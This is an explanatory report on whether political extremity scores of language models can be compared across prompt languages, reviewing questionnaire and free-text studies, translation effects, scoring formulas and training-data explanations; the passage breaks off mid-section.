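# Whether political extremity scores of language models can be compared across languages

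## How a political extremity score is made and where language enters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in dozens of languages, and people ask them about politics in many of these. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to score the political leaning of the replies. Most give the model a questionnaire written for people and score the answers as though a person had filled it in. Much of the early work used only English. Later work in several languages found that the same model can get a different score when asked the same questions in another language. Whether the two scores can be compared to show that the model is more extreme in one language than in the other depends on how they were produced.

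Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements, in English, Spanish and French. The test yields an economic and a social coordinate, each from −10 to +10. Negative numbers mean left-wing on the economic axis and libertarian on the social one. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, scored −5.65 on the economic axis in English and −0.87 in French. Its social coordinate went from −3.87 to 0.31. Its straight-line distance from the centre of the chart was therefore 6.9 units in English and 0.9 in French, so it scored as clearly left-libertarian in English but close to the centre in French. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, moved the opposite way, from 8.4 units in English to 10.2 in French, so switching to French does not move every model towards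 the centre.

### Position, extremity and inconsistency

A position score shows where a model's answers fall on a political axis, such as left to right. An extremity score measures how far the answers lie from a chosen midpoint, or how often they take the strongest option, regardless of direction. If the midpoint is 0, models at −6 and +6 have opposite positions but are equally extreme.

In this report, a model is inconsistent if its answers to different questions point in different political directions. This differs from instability, where the answer to one question changes when someone repeats or rewords it. Averaging the answers conceals inconsistency, a problem political scientists found in voters long before they found it in models. A voter who looks moderate on average may hold moderate opinions throughout, no opinions, or strong opinions that cancel out.

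Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* that models so often look moderate because their strong opinions on opposite sides cancel out. They had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress, decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 policy questions from a large American election survey. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. A further test, on replies to real users' political questions, gave a clearer example. Grok 4.1 Fast, from the company xAI, had a net liberal lean of 7.1 percentage points, close to the 6.3 points of the older OpenAI models that had first replied to those users. Yet about a third of Grok's replies counted as either liberal or conservative, compared with about a fifth of the OpenAI replies.

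The survey part of the study supports the argument less fully. Every model was on the Democratic side overall. Roughly half of the models' positions on single issues were more liberal than those of the average strong Democrat, while only about 3% were more conservative than those of the average strong Republican, so there were few strongly conservative positions to offset the liberal ones. Aldahoul and colleagues also coded each answer as +1 or −1 by direction and took the variance. The models averaged 0.60, about the same as strong partisans and below the median voter's 0.79. A variance of 0.60 means that about 82% of the answers point the same way. The court cases produced the most even split, with a median variance of 0.99 out of a possible 1, but the text of a case seldom shows which side is the conservative one, and the models may have split their votes because they lacked that cue.

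Even if these doubts are right, an average near the middle does not prove that the answers are moderate. The study offers no evidence about language. The questionnaires and tasks that produce its scores are all American, and it compares models, assigned roles and prompt wordings.

### Picking an option on a questionnaire

In the more common method, the model reads a statement and picks one of a few fixed options. The Political Compass Test, for example, uses statements about the economy, personal values, wider society, religion, sex, and the respondent's view of the country and the world. A typical statement is "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, but there is no neutral option.

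Each option on each statement carries a weight for the economic axis and a weight for the social axis. Scoring means looking up the weights of the chosen options, adding them up for each axis and rescaling the two sums:

economic coordinate = (sum of economic weights ÷ 8) + 0.38

social coordinate = (sum of social weights ÷ 19.5) + 2.41

The site's operators do not publish these details, or at least had a policy against doing so in 2017, according to an FAQ entry reproduced in iiab.live's *The Political Compass*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. Researchers use a reconstruction instead. They agree on its constants but differ slightly on how many statements count toward each axis. Levy Yeyati and colleagues count 18 economic statements, 43 social ones and one with no weight on either axis, while Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*,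 count 17 economic and 45 social.

GPT-3.5's published economic coordinates imply weighted sums of −48.25 in English and −10 in French, each averaged over four runs. Dividing by 8 gives −6.03 and −1.25, and adding 0.38 gives the published −5.65 and −0.87. On the social axis, the French answers summed to −41. Dividing by 19.5 gives −2.10, which would put the model on the libertarian side, but adding the constant 2.41 moves it to 0.31, slightly on the authoritarian side.

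The constants matter more for extremity than for position. Subtracting the English coordinate from the French one cancels them, since they appear in both, but they remain in a distance from the centre of the chart. A respondent whose weights sum to zero on both axes lands at 0.38 and 2.41, and landing at the centre takes sums of about −3 and −47. The test's designers chose the centre, and nothing in the scoring ties it to an absence of opinion or to the average voter of any country.

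The other common type of questionnaire is the voting advice application, an election website that matches a user's responses to statements about current issues with those of parties or candidates. The Dutch site Kieskompas, for example, asks visitors about 30 propositions and plots each visitor as a point among the parties. Researchers have also given such statements to language models. In an early case described by Gurgurov and colleagues, Hartmann and colleagues gave ChatGPT 630 statements from European voting advice applications and the Political Compass Test, and found an overlap of more than 72% with the Green parties of Germany and the Netherlands. Such a match places the model relative to the parties of one country. To turn it into an extremity score, someone must also decide where the middle of that country's politics lies.

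### Scoring free text

Few people give chatbots multiple-choice surveys, so some researchers have the model write text instead and use a second system to score it. This system may be a classifier, which is a model trained on examples that people have labelled, or a judge model, which is a general language model that follows written grading instructions.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, asked two models for blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about the statements of the Political Compass Test. A version of GPT-4 then labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. On 200 texts that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs 99% of the time for one model and every time for the other. However, the labels don't record how strongly a text agrees or disagrees, so they can't be used for a measure of extremity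 that relies on the strongest answers.

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort replies into agree, disagree, neutral and unrelated. They subtracted the share of disagreement from the share of agreement, separately for right-wing and left-wing statements. The position score is the right-wing figure minus the left-wing figure, divided by two, and runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If a model agrees with 20% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, its right-wing figure is −0.4. If it also agrees with 70% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 10%, its left-wing figure is +0.6, and its score is (−0.4 − 0.6) ÷ 2, or −0.5. A model would score 0 if it stayed neutral on everything, or if it agreed with half of the statements on each side and disagreed with the other half.

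The grading can be unreliable. Aldahoul and colleagues had three judge models label replies as conservative, liberal or neutral, and used the majority label. The average agreement between pairs of judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.38, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Three definitions of extremity

In studies of language models, a political extremity score can measure at least three things: the distance of the model's average position from the origin of the scale, the share of its answers that take the strongest option, or its distance from a human population. These measures can give conflicting results even on a tiny questionnaire.

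This example uses three invented statements on one left–right axis. A strongly left-wing answer scores −2, a left-wing answer −1, a right-wing answer +1 and a strongly right-wing answer +2. One model responds to the statements in three prompt languages, A, B and C. The prompt language is the language of the question and instructions. The comparison population is an electorate with an average score of −1.

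| Prompt language | Answers | Average position | Distance from the origin | Strongest options | Distance from the electorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| B | −2, +2, −1 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| C | +1, +1, −1 | +0.33 | 0.33 | 0 of 3 | 1.33 |

The model is most extreme in language A when extremity is measured by distance from the origin, even though it never gives a strong answer in that language. It is most extreme in B when measured by the share of strongest options, and in C when measured by distance from the electorate. Ranking the languages by inconsistency gives yet another ordering. On the plus-or-minus-one coding that Aldahoul and colleagues used, B and C are equally inconsistent because each has two answers on one side and one on the other, although the answers in B are much stronger.

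Each of these definitions is valid, but each involves a choice. The origin depends on the constants in the scoring formula. The share of strongest options depends on how readily a respondent says "strongly", which is partly habit and partly politics. Comparing a model with a human population requires choosing the population. For single issues, Aldahoul and colleagues use a scale on which 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican, which puts the median American voter near 0.30, well below the midpoint. The choice of group matters a good deal. GLM 5 Turbo, one of their 43 models, was among the most conservative-leaning when compared with members of Congress and among the most liberal when compared with ordinary voters, though the task also differed between the two comparisons.

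### Criticism of the Political Compass Test

Most of the multilingual evidence comes from the Political Compass Test, and researchers have doubted for some time that it suits language models. In early 2024 Röttger and colleagues reviewed twelve studies that used the test on language models and found that ten of the studies instructed the model to pick an option. When they left that instruction out, the ten models they tested often refused, evaded the question or gave replies that fit none of the options. Even the most compliant model did so on about a quarter of the statements, and several gave no usable answers at all.

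Rewording the prompt also changed the scores, even in English and with the same 62 statements. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceived" a statement and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to state its opinion, which increased its distance from the origin from 2.4 to 5.4. A similar change of verb moved a small Mistral model from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5), but its distance hardly changed, from 6.3 to 6.9. The same kind of rewording can therefore change extremity in one model and mostly position in another. Answer format also affected the results. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and the reverse happened on no statement.

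These models date from 2023, so their instability is not a fair estimate for current ones. Newer models' answers also change with the wording of the instruction, though. In Aldahoul and colleagues' survey test, which included several much more recent systems, answers under three rewordings of the instruction agreed with the original answers at an average kappa of about 0.77.

Faulborn and colleagues examined the questionnaire itself, the Political Compass Test. They object that nobody has documented how it was developed or tested, that some statements have little to do with politics (one is about astrology) and that others are loaded. They compared it with the political items of the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. Eleven models responded to 89 statements from the two sources in 30 prompt versions, three times each. The Political Compass Test exaggerated the overall left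 lean of GPT-3.5 and the cultural lean of several Llama and Mistral models, but the choice of questionnaire made little difference for GPT-4. GPT-3.5's answers to one pair of items suggest a reason. It agreed with the Political Compass Test statement that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, which counts as a right-wing answer, and with the World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as a left-wing one.

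The two questionnaires still ranked the models in broadly similar order, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.71 on economic items and 0.6 on cultural ones. A tau of 0.6 means that about four in five pairs of models are in the same order on both questionnaires. Faulborn and colleagues say their results do not discredit earlier work with the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test similarly, arguing that the fixed format loses nuance but makes large comparisons manageable, and that earlier work by Rozado found that models lean in the same direction on many different questionnaires. This is a reasonable case for trusting the test on direction but a much weaker one for trusting it on extremity, because a questionnaire can get every model's direction right and still exaggerate how far some models, but not others, are from the centre.

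### Where language enters

Language can change a score at four points, and only one of them is the model.

The process starts with a translated statement, which can be stronger, vaguer or more old-fashioned than the original. The Political Compass Test has official versions in 14 languages, so researchers don't have to translate it themselves, but being official doesn't make the versions equivalent. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore treat their main results as the combined effect of the language and that language's version of the questionnaire.

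The instructions and answer labels that accompany a statement may come from a different translation source than the statement itself. Gurgurov and colleagues used the official statements in all 14 languages but machine-translated the eleven prompts around them with DeepL and Google Translate. This matters, given the "perceive" and "state" results in English. The labels also create a problem specific to extremity scores, because a model with the same inclination will choose the strongest answers less often in a language where the usual translation of "strongly agree" is more forceful. Asking the model to reply with a number, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues did, makes the reply easier to read but doesn't change the wording of the options.

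Language also enters through the model. Levy Yeyati and colleagues note that training data differ between languages in volume, in how issues are usually framed and in institutional vocabulary, and that the supervision a model gets after initial training differs too. Any of these differences could change the model's answer to a faithfully translated question, or make it refuse more readily in one language than in another. When people say that a model's politics depend on the language, they normally mean a difference in the model itself.

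The last step is scoring. For a questionnaire, a program reads the chosen option and uses a table of weights to convert it into a number. Studies apply the same table to every language, which assumes measurement invariance, meaning that respondents with the same underlying position get the same score whatever their language. For free text, a classifier or judge model assigns the score, and it may make more mistakes in some languages than in others. Scoring also requires a midpoint from which to measure extremity. A researcher can measure a model's French answers against French voters or against the American voters used for English, and the two choices will give the same answers different extremity scores.

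## The case that a model's politics change with the language

One view is that a model's politics change with the prompt language. In its strongest form, the argument is that people who use the same chatbot in different languages get systematically different political answers to the same question. Noisy measurement could explain random differences, but not why models from different companies shift in the same direction. Unless the translations are at fault, the models must have learned different things from text in different languages.

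Some studies supporting this view give models a general political questionnaire in many languages. Others have models write about China and the United States in English and Chinese. The questionnaire studies cover far more languages, but the studies in English and Chinese provide stronger evidence.

### Language compared with nationality

Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, gave the Political Compass Test to 15 models, including GPT-4o and open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. They compared the effect of the prompt language with that of assigning the model a nationality. To test nationality, they kept the prompts in English and added a phrase such as "As a French citizen" for each of the 50 most populous countries. To test language, they gave the test in the 33 official languages of those countries without assigning a nationality.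 A third condition combined the two. They collected up to five valid answers to each statement and kept the most common one.

They then averaged each model's coordinates in each condition to find a central point, and measured how far the separate results lay from it. A model that scored the same in every language would have a distance of 0. Across the 15 models, the average distance was 1.24 units for nationalities and 3.15 for languages, so language spread the results about two and a half times as far as nationality did. Language had the larger effect in every model, though the ratio varied from 1.3 for Mistral 7B to 5.4 for Gemma-2 2B. (The number before the B gives a model's size in billions of parameters, the values that it learns in training.)

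The combined condition separates the effect of language from that of nationality. A model answering as a Canadian in French can be compared with the same model answering as a Canadian in English, which changes only the language, or answering in French with no nationality, which changes only the nationality. With 15 models and two axes, there are 30 comparisons of each kind. Changing the language made a significant difference (p below 0.01) in 19 comparisons, and changing the nationality in 11. The caption of the results table swaps the labels of the two tests, but the distances agree with the description in the text.

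The central points averaged (−3.14, −3.21) for nationalities and (−1.24, −1.93) for languages, which are 4.5 and 2.3 units from the centre of the chart. Averaging scattered results pulls the central point inwards, so the shorter distance for languages does not show that the models are half as extreme in other languages as in English.

The language figures are based on less complete data than the nationality figures. One unanswered statement disqualified a whole test, and no model completed the test in all 33 languages. Mistral 7B completed it in 14 and the best models in 28, whereas every model completed it for at least 48 of the 50 nationalities. In Thai, every model answered only "strongly disagree", which doesn't reflect their politics but adds to the spread. Helwe and colleagues suspect that the translation may be the cause. They translated the statements and answer options with Google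 Translate, so the language distances include translation errors, unlike the nationality distances, which came from prompts in English.

### Whether larger models differ more by language

Gurgurov and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the official versions of the test. Each of their seven open models had 11 scores per language on each axis, one for each wording of the instructions. For each of the 91 pairs among the 14 languages, they tested whether scores tended to be higher in one language than in the other, and they corrected for the number of tests. The table gives the number of pairs with a significant difference.

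| Model | Social axis | Economic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31 | 25 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 16 | 13 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 49 | 31 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 43 | 33 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 28 | 36 |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 53 | 44 |

In every model, some languages differed by more than rewording the instructions could explain. The largest model in each family had more pairs of languages that differed significantly than the smallest did. Gurgurov and colleagues take this to mean that larger models develop political views that are more finely differentiated by language.

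Helwe and colleagues seem at first to have found the same thing, since they describe smaller models as politically steadier. In four of their five families, the largest model's results varied more across languages than the smallest model's. In the Gemma-2 family, for example, the distance rose from 2.95 at 2B to 3.63 at 27B. The exception was GPT-4o (3.41), which varied less than GPT-4o-mini (3.75). Variation also didn't rise steadily through the sizes in between, as Qwen2.5-7B varied slightly more than the 72B version.

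However, a count of significant pairs does not measure how far apart the languages are, and it can rise even when the gap between them shrinks. Suppose a small model's 11 scores are spread evenly from −3 to +1 in one language and from −1 to +3 in another. The averages are 2 units apart, but the ranges overlap so much that the difference isn't significant after correcting for 91 tests. Suppose a larger model responds more consistently, and its scores run from −4.2 to −3.8 in one language and from −3.7 to −3.3 in the other. Its averages are only half a unit apart, but the difference is significant because the ranges don't overlap.

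Gurgurov and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney U test, which uses only the rank order of the scores. Once two sets of 11 scores no longer overlap, the corrected p-value stays at about 0.007, however far apart the sets are. Many of the published p-values are almost exactly this value.

Cohere's Aya-Expanse models seem to be a real case of this. The 8B model's results were scattered over several quadrants of the chart, while the 32B model's clustered tightly on the libertarian left. Yet the number of significant pairs rose on both axes. Gurgurov and colleagues report that larger models mostly varied less across languages. Their results on distance therefore point in the opposite direction from those of Helwe and colleagues, who used different models, more languages and machine translation. Whether larger models differ more by language is still an open question.

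### Non-answers in the same study

Gurgurov and colleagues also counted non-answers, meaning refusals, evasions and replies that fit none of the options. The Qwen models gave almost none. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.5 in English but 27.0 in Spanish and 29.3 in Russian, and Aya-Expanse-32B averaged 0.7 in English but 24.8 in Persian. The researchers describe these figures as percentages in the paper's text but as counts in the table's caption. Counts out of the test's 62 items fit better, because some entries have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, as a single non-answer in 11 runs would produce. If so, Llama-3.1-8B left nearly half of the test unanswered in Russian.

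A score based on half of the statements is hard to compare with one based on nearly all of them. But non-answers can't explain all of the language differences. Qwen-3-14B answered every statement in 13 of the languages and missed about one per run in Persian, yet its scores on the social axis still differed significantly between 49 pairs of languages.

### Which languages stand out

If the differences are systematic, the same languages should stand out in different models, and to some extent they do. Gurgurov and colleagues found that English answers were usually among the furthest towards the libertarian left. Answers in Slovenian, Turkish, Polish and Persian departed from the general pattern and were often nearer the centre, with Aya-Expanse-8B's Turkish answers on the authoritarian right.

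In *Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI*, Yuksel, Catalbas and Oc (2025) gave the same 14 official versions to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, through their public websites. They asked Gemini each question seven times and kept the most common answer, but assumed ChatGPT would answer consistently. The table shows how the two models differed in four of the languages. Each cell gives the economic and social coordinates, followed by the distance from the centre.

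| Prompt language | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| English | −4.13, −5.49 (6.9) | −5.88, −5.28 (7.9) |
| French | −2.25, −2.31 (3.2) | −2.25, −3.44 (4.1) |
| Turkish | −3.63, −3.18 (4.8) | −5.63, −4.31 (7.1) |
| Persian | 0.25, 2.26 (2.3) | −3.00, −3.33 (4.5) |

Answers in French and Persian scored much closer to the centre than answers in English in both models. Turkish answers were closer only in ChatGPT, and in Gemini they were almost as far left as the English ones. Both models were given the same translated statements, but switching from English to Persian moved ChatGPT's score by 8.9 units and Gemini's by 3.5. A faulty Persian translation could have moved both scores, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT's moved so much further. Part of the difference must come from the models themselves, although the cause could be a poor grasp of Persian as easily as different politics.

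The figures are rough, and the models are old. The paper's discussion gives Gemini's economic coordinate in Persian as −4.88, but its tables give −3.00. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also found GPT-3.5 closer to the centre in French than in English, but by 0.9 units rather than 3.2.

The test has no official version in any of the main languages of Pakistan. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, adapted its 62 statements to Pakistani politics and put them to 13 models in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. Three native speakers of each language checked the translations. OpenAI's GPT models were libertarian-left in English but authoritarian-left in the Pakistani languages. However, the English answers came from the original test, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the adapted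 content.

Their scoring also makes extremity hard to compare across languages. A classifier sorts each reply into one of the four answer options and reports its confidence between 0 and 1. The score is that confidence times 5 for "agree" and times 10 for "strongly agree", with negative scores for disagreement. An "agree" with a confidence of 0.9 and a "strongly agree" with a confidence of 0.45 therefore both score 4.5. If the classifier is generally less confident in Balochi than in Urdu, the Balochi answers will look more moderate even when the opinions are equally strong.

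Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) applied a similar scoring method to small open models from DeepSeek and Mistral in *Bias Beyond Borders*, covering 50 countries and 33 languages. They conclude that the same statements draw systematically different political responses in different languages. Their charts for the DeepSeek model show how often it agreed or disagreed in each language. Agreement rates are weaker evidence than a left–right score, because a model can agree more often with both left-wing and right-wing statements without changing its politics.

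### Writing about China and the United States

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) tested models on a task closer to ordinary use. They grouped 13,374 news articles by topic and chose 60 political issues, 30 about the United States and 30 about China. They inserted each issue into 100 typical writing requests, such as for a letter or a report outline. With three framings of each issue and two languages, this made 36,000 prompts for each model. They translated the issues and writing requests by hand. The models were GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3 from American companies, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 from Chinese ones.

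A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded every text as only positive about the issue, mostly positive, neutral, mostly negative, only negative or a refusal. It was chosen from six candidates by comparing their grades with human labels on 500 texts. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.81 in English and 0.80 in Chinese, so the grading alone is unlikely to explain large differences between the languages.

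The table shows the results on issues about China as percentages of all replies, with English first and Chinese second. "Critical" covers texts that are mostly or only negative, and "one-sided" covers texts that are only positive or only negative.

| Model | Only positive | Critical | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 → 22.1 | 33.4 → 17.9 | 17.9 → 27.0 |
| Llama-3.3 | 7.0 → 16.7 | 39.7 → 32.6 | 27.2 → 31.5 |
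| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9 → 30.2 | 34.1 → 14.8 | 21.9 → 33.8 |
| Qwen-3 | 6.3 → 29.5 | 27.1 → 10.8 | 13.0 → 31.4 |

All four models, including the American ones, wrote more favourably about China in Chinese, which suggests that the developer's nationality isn't the whole explanation. To compare the influence of language and nationality, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of percentages differ and is 0 when they are identical. Averaged over the issues, it was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models. Language mattered most on Chinese subjects such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance and the handling of COVID-19. On most American issues, the model's origin mattered more than the language.

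Lim and Röttger describe a symmetrical pattern in which Chinese prompts favour China and disfavour the United States, but the overall figures support only part of this. On the American issues, the share of critical texts rose from about 19% in English to about 30% in Chinese for both Chinese models, but fell from 10.5% to 8.1% for GPT-4o-mini and from 17.8% to 16.3% for Llama-3.3. The share of wholly positive texts on these issues rose in all four models. The American models were therefore more positive about both countries in Chinese, although they became more critical of the United States on some disputes that involve China.

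The share of one-sided texts comes closest to an extremity score, because these texts correspond to the strongest options on a questionnaire. Every model had a larger share in Chinese than in English, on both the American and the Chinese issues. On the American issues, DeepSeek-V3's share was 13.3% in English and 20.5% in Chinese. This comparison depends on the judge model drawing the line between "only" and "mostly" in the same place in both languages, but not on a political midpoint or on how forceful a translated "strongly agree" sounds. The wording of the issues may also matter. "Chinese foreign influence campaigns" produced one of the largest gaps in three of the models, and the English phrase suggests covert meddling, which a literal translation may not.

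Other studies also find that models favour China more when prompted in Chinese. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), all 11 models were more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English. The scoring balances opposite wordings, so saying yes more often in Mandarin doesn't make a model look more pro-Chinese. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) covers more recent models that process images as well as text. Across 21,708 trials, 16.0% of the replies to Chinese prompts framed issues in line with the Chinese state's position, compared with 5.9% of the replies to English prompts. Refusals were slightly rarer in Chinese, at 3.4% against 4.9%.

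### Which studies used machine translation

The studies with the most languages rely most heavily on machine translation.

| Study | Languages | Source of the translations |
|---|---|---|
| Helwe and colleagues | 33 | Google Translate, for statements and answer options |
| Nadeem and colleagues, 50 countries | 33 | Described as human, but credited to Helwe and colleagues |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | 14 | Official statements, machine-translated instructions |
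| Yuksel and colleagues | 14 | Official statements |
| Nadeem and colleagues, Pakistan | 5, plus English | Translations checked by native speakers |
| Lim and Röttger | 2 | Manual translation |

The two studies of 33 languages are not independent evidence, because the later one uses the earlier one's benchmark. The later study also describes the statements as human-translated, which conflicts with Helwe and colleagues' own account. But the case does not depend entirely on machine translation. Lim and Röttger found large shifts with manual translations, and ChatGPT and Gemini moved by very different amounts on the same official statements.

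### Training text as a cause

The most common explanation is that training text differs between languages. Yuksel and colleagues suggest this, along with differences in grammar. They note that ChatGPT's scores in Portuguese, Italian, Spanish and Romanian were close together, and attribute this to the similarity of the languages and a good supply of training text. But French is also a Romance language with plenty of text online, and it was grouped instead with German, Czech and Slovenian. Similarities between scores can't establish a cause. To do that, someone would have to change the training text and see how the answers change.

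In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained versions of Llama 2 13B, an older open model originally trained on relatively little Chinese. Each version was trained on one of three collections of Chinese text: news articles scripted by the government, other articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. Each then went through the same standard English-language training in how to respond to users. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. All three collections made the answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the largest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered that it is,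 while the one trained on scripted news answered that it is not and cited the "people's democracy". The experiment shows that training text can cause such a shift, although Waight and colleagues call it an imperfect stand-in for changing the training data of a large commercial model.

Waight and colleagues also looked for signs that commercial models have learned from the same material. In CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, 3.1 million Chinese documents (1.64% of the Chinese part) shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. The share reached 24% among documents mentioning some political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the material had spread elsewhere. Commercial models given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media completed it correctly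 between 3% and 10% of the time. In a blind test, nine people rated pairs of commercial models' answers to questions about China, and the Chinese answer was more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons.

The effect may not be limited to China. Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Models answering in that language were more favourable to the country's government where the media were less free. This is a correlation, and countries with little media freedom differ from others in many ways. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries, in 114 languages, in the text used to train models, which makes a similar influence elsewhere more plausible.

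There is good experimental evidence that training text is one cause of a model's answers about governments changing with the language. There is much less evidence for the Political Compass Test, where most statements concern the economy, religion or personal morality. Nobody in these studies added Slovenian or Turkish text to a model to see whether its economic coordinate moved.

### Uneven later training

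After a chatbot has learned from large collections of text, developers use example conversations and human ratings to teach it how to respond. They rarely disclose how much of this material is in each language. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that differences in these amounts may explain why non-answers were so rare in English and so common in Persian or Russian.

Uneven later training could also explain why English answers are often the furthest left. Gurgurov and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models leaned conservative before training on human feedback and moved left after it. If most of that feedback is in English and its effect carries over only partly to other languages, English answers will move left the most. This is still a conjecture. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after training on human feedback, in several languages,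 and Gurgurov and colleagues tested only finished chat models.

Another of their experiments suggests that the effect carries over to some degree. They used liberal and conservative texts in English to calculate a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B that separates the two. They then shifted the model's activity along that direction while it took the test. Its answers moved as intended in English, and also in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The transfer was far from perfect, because at one setting that pushed the model towards liberal answers, non-answers in Turkish rose from 0.6 to 32.8 per run. Nadeem and colleagues argue that the directions for different languages don't line up, and they adjust each one to match English before intervening. Even so, a direction calculated from English text could not have moved the Turkish answers if the model's politics in the two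 languages were entirely separate.

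## The case that political opinions carry over between languages

The opposing view is that a model has largely one set of political dispositions and changing the prompt language moves its answers only a little. Developers train a multilingual model on text in many languages, most of it in English, and the same parameters process all of it. The model doesn't have to learn separately in each language what a tax or a border is, so an opinion it picks up from English text may well appear in its Italian answers too. On this view, the large differences between languages in some questionnaire studies come mostly from faulty translations, unstable answers and weak models.

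If political opinions carry over between languages, a model should lean the same way in every language, and changing its politics in one language should change them in the others. Several studies have found the same lean across languages, but a model with separate opinions in each language could also show this by coincidence. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that changed two models' politics in English and then tested them in four other languages.

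### Election statements in five languages

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) required 15 chat models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting advice applications. They tested the models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The statements cover eight policy issues, including environmental protection, the welfare state, migration, and law and order. They published the study in conference proceedings in March 2026.

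Weeber and colleagues first checked whether each model had stable opinions to compare. They wrote each statement in six ways (the original, three paraphrases, a negation and an opposite) and put every version into 12 prompts, which differed in wording and in the order of the answer options. They collected 30 answers to each prompt, for a total of 516,240 per model and language. A model with a stable opinion should give the same answer to a paraphrase and the reverse answer to a negation. They ran six tests of this kind and dropped the nine models that passed fewer than half of them on average. The remaining six were Microsoft's Phi-3.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Cohere's Aya-23-8B and Command R 35B.

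To score a model on an issue, they subtracted the share of answers against it from the share in favour. They reversed the sign for left-wing issues, so that −1 is furthest left and +1 furthest right, and combined the scores for the eight issues into an overall score. They then used a regression to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the model.

On the overall score, none of the other four languages differed significantly from English. On environmental protection, answers in German, Spanish and Italian were significantly more supportive than answers in English. Spanish answers were slightly less supportive of law and order, but not significantly. The models differed from one another far more than the languages did. When Weeber and colleagues tested each model separately on each issue, they found significant language differences only in Command R, Aya-23 and GPT-3.5 Turbo,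 and only on environmental protection and the welfare state, which is at most six of the 48 combinations of model and issue.

The regression allows the effect of language to vary between models and uses Mixtral as the reference model. With the usual coding, the coefficient for German therefore measures the gap between German and English in Mixtral alone, and the gaps in the other models depend on additional terms. Weeber and colleagues report that some of these terms were significant, though they treat the overall result as the main one.

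The separate tests could also miss small differences. Suppose a model's scores on 30 statements range from −0.8 to +0.8 in English, and each is 0.1 higher in German. Comparing each statement with its translation would reveal the shift, because all 30 scores moved the same way. The Kruskal–Wallis test, which Weeber and colleagues used, treats the two languages as unrelated groups of scores, and these groups would overlap almost completely. Gurgurov and colleagues tested scores for a whole questionnaire, which average out the differences between statements. The same small shift could therefore count as significant in their study but not in Weeber and colleagues' study.

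The results also concern models' positions more than their extremity. A model's position can carry over between languages while its answers become more or less extreme. The models could only agree or disagree, so one that agreed with a statement in English and strongly agreed with it in German would get the same score in both. Weeber and colleagues describe earlier work in which Rettenberger and colleagues put European political statements to ChatGPT in English and German and found stronger opinions in German.

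### Training in English and testing in other languages

A model may score similarly in five languages because it uses one set of opinions in all of them, or because it has separate opinions that happen to match, perhaps because the training text leans the same way in each language. Weeber and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart by training the model in English to change its opinions. This should change the answers in all five languages if the opinions are shared, but only the English answers if they are separate.

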